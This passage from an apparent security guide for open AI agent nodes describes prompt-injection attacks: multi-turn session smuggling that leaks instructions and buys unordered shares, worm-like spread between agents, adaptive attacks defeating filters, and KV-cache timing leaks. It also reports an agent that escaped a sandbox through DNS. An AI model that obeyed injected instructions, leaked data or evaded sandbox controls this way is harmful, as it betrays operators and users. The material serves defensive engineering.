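Two scanners that inspect tool code found nothing useful. One gave the honest and malicious versions identical reports, and the other objected only to the wording of a calculator's description. A model that read the complete log afterwards did better, but how well depended on the question:

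| Question to the judging model | Hijacked runs it caught | Clean runs it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Does the log show a backdoor attack? | 61% | 5% |
| Did the agent stray from its task and waste resources? | Nearly 100% | 81% |

Suppose 10 of a node's 1,000 daily tasks are hijacked. The narrow question would catch about 6 of them and raise around 50 false alarms, few enough for a person to review. The broad question would catch all 10 but also flag 800 honest tasks, so a person would still have to review 810 of the 1,000.

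An agent that the node delegates work to is in the same position as this tool. So is a tool server that uses MCP's sampling feature, which lets the server request text from the node's model. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, warns that attackers can use sampling to use up the node owner's quota and to invoke tools covertly. A node that doesn't need sampling should turn it off.

### Persuasion over several turns

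An attacker can spread an attack over several messages, because an A2A task can run for many turns and the node's model retains the earlier ones. In a study of what it calls agent session smuggling, Unit 42 connected a financial assistant to a malicious research assistant over A2A and demonstrated two attacks.

In one example, the financial assistant asked for a briefing on market news. The research assistant replied with harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its conversation with the user, its instructions and a description of its tools. In the other, the research assistant sent additional "processing requirements", and the financial assistant bought ten shares that nobody had ordered. The user of a typical chat interface would have seen only the news summary.

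These are demonstrations, with no success rates, and Unit 42 hadn't seen the technique used in real attacks. In them, the party that received the work attacked the party that sent it. On an open node, the peer that sends the work can be the attacker, since each time the node asks it a question, it can use its reply to try again.

A filter that checks messages one at a time is poorly suited to stopping this attack, because each message can look harmless on its own. Unit 42 suggests "context grounding", in which the agent stores the purpose of the original request and ends the session if later messages drift from it. This suits the financial assistant, whose user is honest. But on an open node, a hostile peer also writes the original request, so it can choose a purpose broad enough to cover its later messages. An open node should instead compare the conversation with the skill listed in its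 agent card.

Two simple rules limit what a peer can achieve through a long conversation, however the model interprets it. The node can fix a task's permissions at the start, so that no later message adds to them. When the node asks for a missing date, its code can accept a date and discard anything else.

### From one agent to the next

A hijacked node can hijack others, because its output becomes their input. The attacker's text only has to include an instruction to pass the text on. Li and colleagues found that nothing in their test system for ANP detected or cleaned up hostile content as it passed from end to end.

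Whether such a message dies out depends on two numbers. Let k be how many other agents a captured agent contacts, and p the probability that each of them obeys. Each capture then leads on average to

R = k × p

new ones. With k = 5 and p = 0.3, R is 1.5, and in a large network the tenth round alone produces about 58 captures. If every node limits itself to three outgoing requests per task, R falls to 0.9. The outbreak then dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 captures, including the original one.

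The calculation assumes that agents respond independently, but many nodes run the same few models, so a message that works on one may work on most of them. The limit on outgoing requests still helps because code enforces it even on captured agents, though an attacker's own agents will ignore it.

A node can also avoid forwarding the peer's words when it delegates a task. It can delegate a hotel search, for example, as a city and two dates, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. Nodes that delegate open-ended research have to pass on more text, so they face more risk.

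### Filters and trained resistance

The most common defence is to recognise hostile text, either with a separate filter or by training the model to resist it. Developers often test such defences on a fixed list of known attacks, which overstates how well they work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt to each one. An automated attacker tries a text, observes the result, then revises the text and tries again. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

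- Two methods that use prompts to emphasise the real task had let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks. They let through more than 95% of adaptive ones.
- A model trained to resist injection, Meta SecAlign, went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the best, PIGuard, 71%.

The attackers could see each filter's confidence score, which a well-run node wouldn't reveal. But human participants in a public competition also got past every defence they faced. Making the filters stricter would have blocked more legitimate text, because many successful attacks looked like routine company policy or a step needed to finish the task. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having against careless attackers.

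Models have improved a lot since then. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report that fixed attacks stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for less than 1% of the attacks that human testers had collected in a public competition. They then built a stronger attacker, in which 16 agents share notes and make up to 320 attempts between them. With Gemini 4 Argon running the attack, this is how often models resisted it in 100 scenarios:

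| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Operators who run their own hardware depend on open-weight models, and the three in the table (Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek) almost always gave in.

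Some of the test conditions favored the attacker. The attacker's goals were harmless tool calls, such as logging a blood pressure reading, and a model may obey those while refusing to steal a password. The team had also switched off the protections that Google runs outside its models. In a smaller comparison with those protections on and an older set of scenarios, a version of the attack that used GLM-5.3 as the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 cases, with up to 25 attempts per case.

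An open node is worse off in other ways. In these tests the hostile text came from a tool, and a model has good reason to distrust instructions from a tool. On an open node, the hostile text can come from the peer whose request the model is carrying out. Rate limits don't prevent an attacker from searching for a message that works, because the token bucket in the earlier example lets one peer send 320 messages in half an hour. An attacker can also practise on its own copy of an open-weight model.

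Experience helps attackers as well. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, an attacker that began with no stored strategies and learned nothing between scenarios failed to succeed within 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios. When it could save and reuse what had worked, the failure rate fell to 5%.

Filters can also make a node less useful. Zeng and colleagues measured this on OpenClaw by giving each defence the same attacks and a set of ordinary, authorised tasks:

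| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| Safety rules added to the agent's instructions | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| AgentDoG, a safety framework for agents | 83.0% | 85.9% |
| LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| ResGate, a permission check | 23.6% | 89.3% |

The added rules and LlamaFirewall each reduced successful attacks by nearly 30 percentage points, but they also reduced ordinary work by about 25 points. They seem to have made the agent more reluctant in general, without making it much better at telling whom to refuse. A guardrail model also adds the risk that an attacker will overload it.

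Checks in ordinary code can do better than defences that rely on the model, if they have something exact to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks aimed at extracting secrets from a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a filter in the application's code that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can't recognise a hijacked booking or an answer that the operator wouldn't have wanted to pay for, because neither contains a specific string to search for. Keeping secrets out of the model's context and having code add the credential when it calls the tool is safer still.

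### Keeping hostile text away from the choice of action

Other defences assume that hostile text will fool any model that reads it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the guiding principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable safety guarantees with current models, and recommends building agents that can do less.

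In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023, a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the data and answers questions about it but has no tools. Suppose a user asks for a document to be summarised and the summary emailed. The privileged model plans these two steps. If the document contains an instruction to delete files, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything.

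*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the pattern fixes which actions run and in what order, but hostile text can still influence the values passed to them. For example, if the user wants the summary sent to "the address in the document", the document's author chooses the recipient.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, deals with this by labeling each value with its source. The privileged model writes its plan as a small program, and the interpreter that runs it adds the labels. Before each tool call, code checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid sending private data to an address found in an untrusted document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of agents, cites strong reported results for CaMeL and a similar system, FIDES, on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. It adds that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay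 usable, and that reviewers should look closely at those exceptions.

One gap is that labels can miss untrusted content's influence on which action the plan takes. Suppose the plan is to pay an invoice if a report approves it, and otherwise to send a rejection. The amount and the recipient come from the trusted user, so their labels pass the check, yet the report's author decides whether the invoice is paid. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that labels that track only data aren't enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels anything that depends on an untrusted decision, but the policy may then block honest invoices too, unless a person approves them.

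Some systems use the pattern's name without providing its guarantee. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, includes a version in which the quarantined model summarises untrusted content and the privileged model reads the summary. This removes much hostile text, but the privileged model still reads words that an attacker has influenced. According to *Twin Agent* (2026), letting more information cross the boundary makes the agent more useful but also increases the risk.

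These designs assume that the request is trusted, but an open node's requests come from strangers. If the operator gives a peer's message to the privileged model, the peer determines the plan. CaMeL would then protect an honest peer from a hostile document, but it would protect the operator from a hostile peer only if the policy also limited what that peer could do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* notes that dual-model designs have fundamental problems when untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions.

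The operator can solve this by writing the plan in advance. A hotel search might run as follows:

1. A model without tools reads the peer's message and extracts a city, two dates and a maximum price.
2. Code checks that the city is on a list, the dates are valid and the price is a number within a sensible range.
3. Code runs the search with those values.
4. Another model without tools writes the answer from the search results, without seeing the peer's original message.

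If the peer misleads the model in step 1, the node searches for the wrong hotel. The peer can't add a tool call, and it can't make the node write an essay, because its words never reach the model that writes the answer. A hostile hotel listing could still distort the answer in step 4.

A node is less useful when it does only the jobs its operator foresaw and refuses unusual requests from peers. The loss is small for a booking service but large for a research agent, which has to choose its next step from what it has just read.

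### Permissions for each request

A node that must let the model choose its actions can still limit the choice. ResGate, which Zeng and colleagues propose, does this before the agent starts. A language model reads the request and fills in a form with the kind of resource needed, the purpose, and the intended action (read, use, transfer or change). Code then compares the form with a fixed list of what the authenticated sender may do. It ignores any claim of identity in the message and refuses any request it can't classify.

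With ResGate in place, attacks on private knowledge still succeeded 58.7% of the time, compared with 6.0% for attacks that misused the owner's identity or reputation. In the tests, the list allowed attackers only status checks, so every successful attack must have reached the code as a status check or as a request that needed no valuable resource. Either the model had filled in the form wrongly or the form had no way to express the harm. The attackers hadn't adapted their prompts to ResGate, and the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that adaptation would help them considerably.

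A check at each tool call can use the actual tool, its arguments and the peer's identity, instead of a prediction of what the request will lead to. The Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard 1.0, which *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites, requires application logic or a policy engine to make access decisions, never the model.

For an unknown peer, the node might start each task with permission only to search public listings. The tool layer would hold a short-lived credential for that search, and the task would not include credentials for email or customer records. If the node passes work to a second agent, it should pass on the peer's permissions rather than its own. Otherwise, the peer could use the second agent to get what the node would have refused.

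Permissions do little to restrict what a peer uses its access for. A peer that may search a database can do so for a competitor, and one that may request text can request any text. Narrower tools reduce this problem. For example, a function that returns the price of one hotel is much harder to misuse than one that accepts any database query.

### Asking a person first

Unit 42 recommends that a human approve hard-to-undo actions outside the conversation. The software pauses the agent and shows the request in a fixed part of the interface or a separate app, where the model can't influence the wording. Code should fill in details such as "buy 10 shares" from the tool call, because a hijacked model may describe the purchase as routine.

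On an open node, a peer can confirm spending from its own account, but the operator has to approve any use of the operator's money, because asking a hostile peer to approve it gives no protection. Each approval takes the operator's time. A node that completes 600 tasks an hour and refers 2% of them to a person produces 12 decisions an hour, day and night. A flood of approval requests could raise that number until the operator approves requests without reading them. The node should limit how many approvals unknown peers can have pending and refuse any request that times out.

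Unit 42 gives no measurements of how well people decide which actions to approve. Human approval suits nodes where consequential actions are rare, and an operator can often avoid the need for it by not offering such actions to strangers.

### What holds when the model is fooled

The table applies only if the code enforcing each defence is correct and the agent can't change or bypass it. Whether the agent can do so depends on how well the operator isolates it.

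| Defence | What holds even if the model is fooled | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, guardrail models and trained resistance | Nothing | Whether a model recognises the attack |
| A plan written by the operator | No tool call outside the plan | The accuracy of the values and the answer |
| Labels on data, as in CaMeL | No value goes where the policy forbids it | Decisions based on untrusted text, unless the labels cover them |
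| ResGate's check of the request | Nobody gains permission by claiming an identity | Whether the model describes the request correctly |
| A permission check at each tool call | No action beyond the peer's permissions | Whether a permitted action serves an acceptable purpose |
| A list of allowed addresses | No connection to any other host | What the model does with text from an allowed host |
| Approval outside the conversation | No listed action without a person's consent | Whether the person pays attention |

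Theft of ordinary model work is the hardest kind of hijacking to prevent. If a node's job is to write text for strangers, permissions cannot block unwanted reports while allowing wanted ones, and only a model or a person can tell them apart. The budget for each task still limits the loss. A peer that tricks a research node into writing software gets at most the 10 cents of computing that the node would have spent on a report.

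## Isolating the compute that serves a peer

If a peer hijacks the agent through the content of a request, and the agent can run commands on the machine that hosts the node's other software, the peer may be able to read other peers' files, copy the operator's credentials or edit the list of permissions. Isolation prevents this by running each peer's work in its own restricted environment. That environment has to keep a hijacked agent from reaching the host machine, other peers' data, the operator's credentials and the internal network. It also has to stop each request from using more than its share of processor time, memory and disk.

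### Five ways to build a sandbox

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls files, memory and devices, and programs request access to them through system calls. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can take control of the whole machine, so sandboxes differ mainly in what they put between untrusted code and the host's kernel.

Process limits provide the least separation between a peer's code and the host, because the code still calls the host's kernel, only with fewer permissions. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that uses two Linux features, Landlock to restrict files and network ports and seccomp to filter system calls. The tool adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time, and a database ran at normal speed inside it. Its memory cap relies on a supervisor that counts what the program asks for, and Wang and Zheng acknowledge that the kernel's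 own control groups are stronger against a program that tries to exhaust memory. They recommend small virtual machines for customers who may be hostile to each other.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, and control groups cap its resources. But the program still uses the host's kernel directly, which is a risk. A strict filter on system calls would reduce that risk but break many programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224.

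gVisor, developed by Google, answers the program's system calls with a second kernel that runs as an ordinary process. That process still needs some services from the host's kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) therefore rates its isolation below that of full virtual machines, and notes that some programs don't run because gVisor lacks the calls they need.

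Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, runs each job in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the processor's virtualisation features and the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the machine. Firecracker's monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, an older, general-purpose monitor. A wrapper called the jailer restricts Firecracker's monitor to 24 system calls, in case an attacker takes it over. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that the commercial agent sandboxes E2B and Vercel Sandbox both use Firecracker.

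WebAssembly is an instruction format that a runtime checks and executes. The code can access only its own block of memory and call only functions the host provides, so it cannot make system calls directly. But several WebAssembly programs often share one process, and a flaw in the runtime exposes all of them. Agache and colleagues rejected similar designs based on language runtimes because their customers needed to run arbitrary Linux programs and because sharing a process makes it harder to resist attacks that infer data from the processor's behaviour. WebAssembly could work for a node whose agent only evaluates formulas or converts files, but it would be too limited for an agent that installs software and runs shell commands.

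| Sandbox | What the code meets first | What it shares with other jobs | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The host's kernel, with rules | Kernel and hardware | About 6 ms for a small command |
| Container | The host's kernel, with a private view of the system | Kernel and hardware | 65 ms for the runtime alone; 572 ms in full |
| gVisor | A second kernel in an ordinary process | Part of the host's kernel, and hardware | 684 ms in full |
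| Firecracker | A guest kernel | A few services of the host's kernel, and hardware | Under 125 ms to boot; 2,422 ms in full |
| WebAssembly | A runtime that checks memory and calls | Often the process, and everything beneath it | Typically under 1 ms once compiled |

The full start-up times come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025), which timed complete container launches on one 8-core machine. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which sells a rival to these systems. Their Firecracker figure is about 20 times the boot time that Agache and colleagues give, mostly because Agache and colleagues timed only until a stripped-down kernel started its first program, while Moore and Zenla also counted the container software on top. An operator can influence much of the start-up time. In Agache and colleagues' tests, replacing the stripped-down kernel with Ubuntu's standard one added 900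 milliseconds. For containers, storage matters more than image size. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (Shamsher Khan, 2026) found that Docker took about twice as long to start from a hard disk as from a solid-state drive, while start-up times for images of 5 and 155 megabytes differed by only 2.5%.

Once a job is running, how much isolation slows it depends on what the job does. In Moore and Zenla's processor test, Docker, gVisor and Kata Containers (another system based on virtual machines) performed within 1% of each other. Firecracker ran at half their speed, probably because the container software used its four virtual processors badly. The systems differ more on network and file operations. A web-server test that took 15 milliseconds under Docker took 220 under gVisor. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes running healthcare agents inside gVisor, reports 2 to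 5 extra milliseconds per new connection and 20% to 40% overhead on sequential file reads. These delays hardly matter for an agent that waits 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer from its model.

### How neighbours still slow each other down

One job can delay another by using the same part of the host's kernel, even when no data crosses between their sandboxes. Anjali and Swift (2025), in *Locked In, Leaked Out*, measured this through kernel locks, which make programs take turns with shared data. They ran two copies of the same job side by side and recorded which locks both used.

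For an image-processing job, containers took shared locks about 270 times as often as Firecracker machines and about 84 times as often as gVisor. The contention was mainly over the file system's journal, which records pending changes to the disk, and the memory allocator. In another test, Anjali and Swift added a new memory-intensive neighbour every ten minutes. Jobs in containers and gVisor slowed down as neighbours were added. After an initial phase, the job in Firecracker kept its speed because its guest kernel reused memory it already had.

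Control groups don't prevent this kind of delay, since each neighbour may stay within its memory limit and still hold a lock that others need. A hostile peer could cause such delays by creating and deleting thousands of small files. For jobs that only compute, Anjali and Swift found little interference on any platform.

All these sandboxes also share the processor, and an attacker can sometimes infer another program's data from its effect on the processor's caches. Agache and colleagues recommend turning off simultaneous multithreading, which runs two programs on one core at once, and not merging identical memory pages between virtual machines. These settings reduce performance somewhat, but Amazon uses them in Lambda and Fargate, its two services that run customers' code on Firecracker.

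### A fresh environment for each task

MicroVMs suit an open node best because its jobs come from strangers. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source system that gives each agent job its own Firecracker machine. Adapted to a node, the sequence looks like this:

1. The node checks the peer's identity and limits, then creates a machine from a read-only image.
2. It sets caps on processor cores, memory, disk and running time.
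3. It copies in the files that the task needs and nothing else. Tracekit Box leaves out anything that looks like a credential file, even if the job's folder contains one.
4. The agent works inside the machine. Its only way out is a set of channels that a program on the host controls.
5. When the task finishes or its time runs out, the host closes the network first and collects the result.
6. The host deletes the machine along with everything the task wrote.

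Deleting the machine keeps one peer from leaving a modified program or a hidden instruction file for the next. Lambda keeps a machine for up to 12 hours and reuses it, but only for the same customer's function. A node could reuse a machine for later steps of one task, but two unknown peers should never get the same one, even one after the other.

The host also has to treat the result as untrusted. A file may be enormous, or its name may point outside the folder the host intended. Tracekit Box returns changes as a list of edits and checks every file before writing any. It requires explicit consent for files that other software runs automatically, such as build scripts. For most nodes, a size limit and a short list of accepted file types would be enough.

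Starting a new microVM for every command would be slow. If an agent runs 30 commands and each full start takes 2.4 seconds, start-up alone takes 72 seconds. Using one microVM per task reduces that to 2.4 seconds, and process limits inside it can still separate the commands, adding about 6 milliseconds per command. Wang and Zheng point out that such limits can also enforce the separation in the dual-model pattern, for example by denying network access to the stage that reads a hostile document. That stage can still pass on misleading text.

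### Controlling outgoing connections

Code in a sandbox with free internet access can attack other sites in the operator's name or send out any data the sandbox holds. Many sandboxes therefore filter connections by domain name, but a filter that covers only web traffic lets other traffic through. Ghosh cites a case, reported by OpenAI in September 2026, of a research agent in a training sandbox that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses. Looking up a name sends it to the domain owner's server, so an agent can send out data by encoding it in a series of names.

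Tracekit Box closes this path by giving the machine no network card. To connect anywhere, the agent has to ask a proxy on the host, which looks up the name itself. If the name isn't on the operator's list, the proxy waits for somebody to approve it before looking it up. The proxy refuses connections to internal addresses and the cloud's metadata service even if the operator's list includes them. For encrypted connections, it also checks that the server named at the start is the one the agent asked for, which stops an agent from using a permitted name to reach a different site.

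By default, Tracekit Box holds a request for an unlisted host for up to two minutes while a person decides whether to allow it. That works for a developer watching one agent, but on an open node strangers could generate these requests all day. An open node should use the stricter setting, which refuses unlisted hosts immediately.

An agent can leak data through a host it is allowed to reach. If it has access to a public code repository, for example, it can upload private data there. Some package servers fetch files from other sites on request, and Ghosh warns that they can relay data onwards. Tools such as Sandlock can reduce the risk by restricting a program to certain request methods and paths on a site. To apply such rules to encrypted traffic, however, the proxy has to decrypt it, so the software in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate.

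### Using credentials that the agent never sees

An agent often needs a credential to do its job, such as a key for a hotel database. If the key is inside the sandbox, a captured agent can copy it. A credential broker keeps the key outside and adds it to requests as they leave. In Tracekit Box, this works as follows:

1. The operator gives the key to the host and names the exact site and the part of the request where it belongs.
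2. The agent gets a random placeholder and uses it like a real key.
3. When a request to that site passes through the proxy, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key.
4. If the placeholder turns up anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request and records it.
5. The proxy removes the key from the site's replies, in case the site repeats it.

A hijacked agent can't steal the key, but it can still use the key until the task ends. If the key allows deletions, the agent can make them with the placeholder. The operator should therefore create a key with only the permissions the task needs, and have the proxy refuse other kinds of request.

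Attackers can also supply their own key. If the list permits a storage service where the attacker has an account, a hostile request can include the attacker's key so that the agent saves private data to that account. The proxy can prevent this by rejecting every request to the service that doesn't carry the node's placeholder.

Calls to the model can also go through the proxy. The proxy then holds the provider's key and can count each task's tokens and spending where the agent cannot change the total.

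The main evidence for Tracekit Box is its developer's own tests. All 13 end-to-end checks passed on real hardware, including those for the blocked metadata address and the placeholder. Automated tests that fed malformed input to the code found nine faults, which Ghosh fixed. These results show that the mechanisms work as designed, but not how well they would withstand a determined attacker. The first version doesn't use Firecracker's jailer, so it lacks the second barrier around the virtual machine monitor.

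### What a sandbox around tools leaves out

Many developers put only the tools in a sandbox, while the agent program runs outside and sends commands into it. This contains a hostile script, but the program outside still holds the conversation, the agent's memory and often its credentials. If one program serves many peers and keeps their conversations in a common store, a hijacked agent may be able to read that store without running any code. The operator can put the whole agent in the sandbox, as Tracekit Box does, or start a separate agent program for each task, with access only to the records of the peer it serves.

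Either way, the model usually runs outside the sandbox. AWS built Firecracker without support for graphics processors or other accelerators, and loading a 140-gigabyte model for every request would be far too slow. All the sandboxes therefore send their prompts to one model server. Peers still compete for accelerator time and memory on that server, and only its scheduler can divide them fairly.

The model server can also leak information between peers through its key-value cache. When the server reuses the cache for requests that begin with the same text, it starts answering the later request sooner. For example, a server that reads 5,000 tokens a second starts its answer 0.4 seconds sooner if it has already processed the first 2,000 tokens of the request. A peer can easily measure that difference, so it can find out what someone else has sent by submitting guesses and timing the answers.

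*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes three published attacks of this kind and reports a 100% success rate for reconstructing other users' prompts. The attacker has to guess the text, so predictable messages, such as a standard form with one private field, are the most exposed. Heavy traffic can hide the timing signal, an effect that *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines, but an attacker can wait until traffic is light. Hiding the delay before the first word may not be enough. *Mirage* (2026) assumes an attacker who times the whole answer as it arrives, and mentions related leaks through the lengths of encrypted messages and techniques that speed up generation.

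### Separate caches and separate accelerators

The leak exists because the server labels its cache entries by their text alone. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes adding to each label a secret value tied to the authenticated caller, so that identical text from two peers gets different labels and neither peer can match the other's entries. False identities don't help an attacker, since each new one starts with an empty cache. If the node treats all anonymous callers as one caller, they share a cache and can spy on each other, so each anonymous session should get its own secret.

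Separate caches lose the benefit of sharing, as *Mirage* notes. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples needs 327,680 bytes of cache per token. If the node puts 2,000 tokens of its own instructions before every message, one copy of their cache takes 0.66 gigabytes. Separate copies for fifty peers take 33 gigabytes, or 18% of the 180 available, and the server has to process the instructions once for each peer.

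An operator can avoid most of this overhead by sharing the cache for the instructions, which are the same for every caller, and separating the cache for everything after them. *Governing the KV Cache* includes a variant, boundary salting, that also lets callers reuse some entries without losing the isolation. Other systems decide whether to share the cache entry by entry. SafeKV, which *Mirage* describes, looks for private content and shares the rest, so its protection depends on recognising what is private. A fixed boundary is safer on a node because the operator knows exactly where its instructions end.

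Partitioning the accelerators separates peers more completely but reduces capacity much more. Suppose the operator splits the four 80-gigabyte accelerators into two pairs, one for partners and one for unknown peers. Each pair needs its own 140-gigabyte copy of the model, which leaves 20 gigabytes for caches, enough for 7 requests of 8,000 tokens. The two pairs together hold 14 such requests, compared with 68 when all peers share the four accelerators. Some accelerators can be split into partitions with their own memory and processors, but a partition of 10 or 20 gigabytes holds only a small model. A second, smaller model for unknown peers may be a reasonable compromise. It keeps their load and cache away from partners, though it doesn't protect unknown peers from each other.

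### When the sandbox itself has a flaw

Some bugs in isolation software let code escape the sandbox. In November 2025, the developers of runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and many other systems, disclosed three such flaws. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), from the foundation that hosts many container projects, rates two of them 7.3 out of 10 for severity. In all three, runc didn't check carefully enough that the system files it connects or writes to while setting up a container were the ones it expected. An attacker who substituted another file could gain access to the host or crash it. The advisory from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, lists 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 as the fixed versions for one of the flaws.

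A milder flaw in runc followed in June 2026. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, reported that a malicious container image could make limited changes to the host's files. Versions 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 fixed it. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-41579*, attackers can't exploit the flaw through Docker, but some other container tools remain exposed. Debian had already fixed runc in its development version, but its page still listed the packages in its two latest stable releases as vulnerable. An operator who relies on a distribution's packages should therefore check the runc version, and shouldn't run images that peers supply.

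Software that connects containers to accelerators gives code another way to escape, because it runs with high privileges while it sets up the container. Moore and Zenla's list of recent container escapes includes one from 2024 in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. In July 2025, NVIDIA fixed another serious flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. That flaw was in the set-up steps and could let an attacker run code with elevated privileges. A node that keeps accelerators out of its sandboxes doesn't expose this software to strangers' code, but the model server may still depend on the software, so it still has to be kept up to date.

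Moore and Zenla examined seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024 and concluded that a separate kernel for each job would have contained all of them. They did the analysis for their own product, but the reasoning also applies to Firecracker. A runc escape inside a microVM gives the attacker only the guest system, which the node is about to delete. But Moore and Zenla also cite attacks in which code inside Kata or Firecracker virtual machines causes harmful work in the host's kernel, which still handles some operations for its guests. Operators therefore have to patch the host whichever sandbox they use.

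### Flooding the sandboxes

Each new sandbox uses processor time and memory before it does any useful work, so a peer can overload a node by making it create many of them. Start-up takes up the largest share of running time in short tasks. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) reports that starting the container took about 65% of the total running time of several small jobs. Starting several containers at once can slow each one further, because they compete for the kernel's records of which process belongs to which group. This competition sometimes took up to half the start-up time.

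Firecracker can start many virtual machines at once with little delay. When Agache and colleagues started 50 at a time on a 48-core server, 99% booted within 146 milliseconds. With 100 at a time, that rose only to 153 milliseconds. Memory is more likely than startup time to limit a node. Firecracker adds only about 3 megabytes per machine, but the job inside can use as much memory as the operator allows. If a node accepts 5 tasks a second and each keeps its machine for a minute, then by Little's law an average of 300 machines exist at once. With a limit of 1 gigabyte each, they can use 300 of the 384 gigabytes in Agache and colleagues' server.

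Cloud providers promise more memory than they have, since most customers use only part of their allowance at any moment. Amazon has run Lambda with up to ten times as much memory promised as available. Agache and colleagues explain that this works because unrelated customers are rarely busy at the same time. A Sybil attacker can make a hundred supposedly unrelated peers busy in the same second, so an open node should promise unknown peers little more memory than it can provide.

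Many operators keep a pool of machines that have already booted, so that tasks in normal traffic don't wait for one to start. By Little's law, the pool size is the number of starts per second times the start-up time, so a node that needs 5 machines a second and takes 2.4 seconds to start each one should keep about 12 ready. The pool doesn't add capacity. A flood empties it within seconds, and every later task waits for a full start. Separate pools for partners and unknown peers keep a flood from unknown peers from using up the partners' machines.

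The node can also create fewer machines. Many tasks need only the model, so a node whose agent program runs outside the sandbox can wait to create a machine until the agent first calls a tool that needs one. When a task is half-open, the node can save the task's files, delete the machine and start another if the peer replies. As with tasks, each peer needs a cap on simultaneous machines and another on new machines per minute.

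The components that guard the sandboxes need limits too. In Tracekit Box, a separate program called the signer must approve and record every connection and command, and if it stops responding, everything is refused. This is secure, but if one signer serves every sandbox, a peer that overwhelms it stops the whole node. Tracekit Box already records at most 20 refused connections a second per machine. An open node should limit permitted connections and commands in the same way.

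## A hardened node worked through with numbers

This example combines the defences on one research node that answers questions from public sources. Suppose the node runs the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples on four 80-gigabyte accelerators and generates 2,000 tokens a second across all requests. Unknown peers share 30% of that, or 600 tokens a second. No task may generate more than 2,000 tokens, including reasoning and tool calls. These figures are illustrative, and an operator would have to replace them with measurements.

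### A stranger's request, check by check

The node runs its checks roughly in order of cost.

| Check | Setting for unknown peers | If the request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Connection | 20 open connections per address block, 500 in total | The proxy closes the connection |
| 2. Size and format | 8 kilobytes of text and one file of up to 1 megabyte | The node returns an error without reading further |
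| 3. Identity | A signature that covers the body, with a key on a registered domain; 20 key fetches a second for all strangers | The node counts the failure against the network address |
| 4. Fee and allowance | One cent per task; ten tasks a minute and two half-open tasks per domain | The node asks for payment or gives a time to return |
| 5. Reserved budget | 2,000 tokens written, 20,000 read, three minutes | The node refuses the task or offers a smaller one |
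| 6. Queue | 12 tasks running and 6 waiting | The node refuses at once with status 503, "service unavailable" |
| 7. Sandbox | One microVM with 1 gigabyte of memory and access to listed public hosts | The task fails and the host deletes the machine |
| 8. Reply | A size limit, and a completed payment | The node withholds the result |

Suppose an unknown peer asks for a comparison of three public reports. Its message is 3 kilobytes long and passes the first two checks. The domain is new to the node, so the node fetches the key, verifies the signature and checks the one-cent payment. It then reserves the full budget.

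The reading budget limits how many model calls the agent can make. If the first call reads 2,000 tokens and each later call reads 1,500 more than the one before, four calls read a total of 17,000 tokens. A fifth would bring the total to 25,000, which is over the budget, so the agent has to answer by the fourth.

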